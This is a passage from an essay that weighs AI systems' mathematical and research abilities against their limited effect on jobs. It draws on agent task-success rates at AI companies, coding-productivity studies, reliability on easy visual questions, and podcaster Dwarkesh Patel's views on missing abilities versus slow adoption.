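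Neither result shows that learning mathematics made models better at forecasting or persuasion. Developers can use old forecasting questions for practice if the model has not seen the answers, and models have read a vast amount of persuasive writing. Patel's theory about repeatable practice can therefore explain forecasting fairly easily, but it explains persuasion less well, because nobody can return a donor to the same state of mind and try a different appeal. The canvassing result is slight evidence for a more general ability, or at least for skills that models can pick up from reading.

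### Work inside AI companies

AI companies are a good place to look for the limits of AI at work, because their employees have the best models and know how to use them. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

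OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report from November, estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers presumably chose tasks they thought suited the agents, so the agents might do worse on a random sample of research work.

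The order of these results is a problem for Patel's theory. Code for serving models should be fairly good for practice, since developers can test whether it works and how fast it runs. It is less obvious how to grade an agent on whether it noticed something odd in a training run. Perhaps the code is harder for other reasons, such as the size of the system it has to fit into. But how easy a task is to check and repeat does not by itself predict how well agents do it.

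Google DeepMind found something similar in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure includes changes where a person had to correct faulty code, making up for something the AI can't do, and changes where a person only told it which feature to build, which may be because that decision belongs to the company.

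A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain much of the difference. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and the rest spent designing, reviewing and testing it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), those 36 hours shrink to about 13. The whole release then takes about 77 hours, so the team can produce 30% more releases in the same time. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth writing. Either way, judging AI's effect on work by the amount of code it wrote would greatly overestimate that effect.

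### Questions that people find easy

Models can still fail at tasks that need no special training. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had previously got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

This is a very good score, and it would be wrong to say that the best models lack common sense. But Kelly and colleagues also counted how often the models answered every repeated try and close variant of a question correctly. On this measure, the average for the top five fell to 86%. An AI that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes independently would get five out of five versions of a question right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵).

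Small error rates like this matter in a long job. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, the same AI would finish it correctly only 22% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic for most jobs, because human workers and AI agents notice and repair many of their mistakes. Still, it explains why a model that answers nearly every easy question correctly may need someone to check its work. This weakness is partly hidden in olympiad problems, because a contestant can go back over a proof before handing it in. Some mistakes at work, such as sending an email to the wrong customer, can't be undone.

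Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with questions about text. Epoch AI suspected that the 2025 gold medallists had made up for poor vision by calculating, which can work in mathematics but doesn't help a video editor see that a shot is out of focus.

### Why so much work remains

The remaining gap between AI's mathematical ability and its effect on jobs has three possible explanations. Models may lack abilities the jobs require, firms may be slow to use the abilities models have, or too little time may have passed. All three are probably true to some degree, and different evidence supports different explanations.

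When a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day, Patel replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He thought it was wrong to conclude that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. In his view, models were still worse than people at almost everything, and the well-defined programming tasks they excelled at were a small part of the information technology sector, which he put at 1% of the economy.

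Evidence from the AI companies supports this explanation better than Patel's general impression does. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and reluctance to use AI can hardly be the reason. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used as much as $23,000. The failures on easy visual questions also have nothing to do with how firms organise their work.

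Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation where AI already does a job as well as people do. If AI can raise nearly three times as much money as professional canvassers, a charity that still relies only on canvassers probably has a reason other than AI's ability. It may not know about the result, or its donors may object to hearing from a machine. Slow adoption could also explain the difference between coding activity and software releases, if firms have not yet changed how they review and test code. dynomight made the same point about mathematics, comparing AI to batteries that became a hundred times cheaper. People would eventually redesign the whole energy system around such batteries, but dynomight was still automating parts of an old way of working.

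Adoption varies even within a single company. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers' use of coding agents was growing faster than other teams' use. The other teams may have been slower to change their habits, or the agents may have been less useful for their work. Usage figures alone aren't enough to tell which, because either would slow adoption.

There is strong evidence that too little time has passed for some uses of AI to emerge. The model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was not available to the public when OpenAI announced the result, so no other firm could have adopted it. Patel made his remark about GPT-6 and video editing four days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Abilities are also changing quickly. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. In November, METR's *AI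 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

The Riemann hypothesis shows that a current failure may not last. In July, forecasters on Metaculus expected it to be resolved in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected 2035. Mowshowitz noted that many of them do not update their forecasts continuously, so these dates exaggerate how surprised they were. Still, anyone who listed the hypothesis in August as something AI couldn't do would have had to remove it by the end of November.

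In 2023, Patel suggested that an AI able to win gold would already be AGI. The systems that won gold in 2025 were not AGI, and neither were the much stronger ones that solved Millennium Prize problems in 2026. AI may still take over a large share of jobs before July 2027, two years after the first gold medals, but that would not make his original expectation correct, because it would be due to abilities that developers added after the medals.

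Studying firms that keep using the same model for a year could help separate missing abilities from slow adoption. If slow adoption is the main problem, the amount of work the model does should keep growing as people learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. If the model lacks necessary abilities, that amount should soon level off, then jump when a better model arrives. Developers release new models so often that few firms will deliberately keep the same one for a year.

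Patel's own podcast is a small example. He has said in sponsor messages, which may flatter the products, that one AI tool cuts the advertisements out of his episodes for a Chinese video site and that another makes animations of websites. So he already uses AI for parts of the production, has easy access to the best models and would save money if one of them could do the rest. He still needs a human editor, and the reason cannot be that he is ignorant of AI or reluctant to use it.
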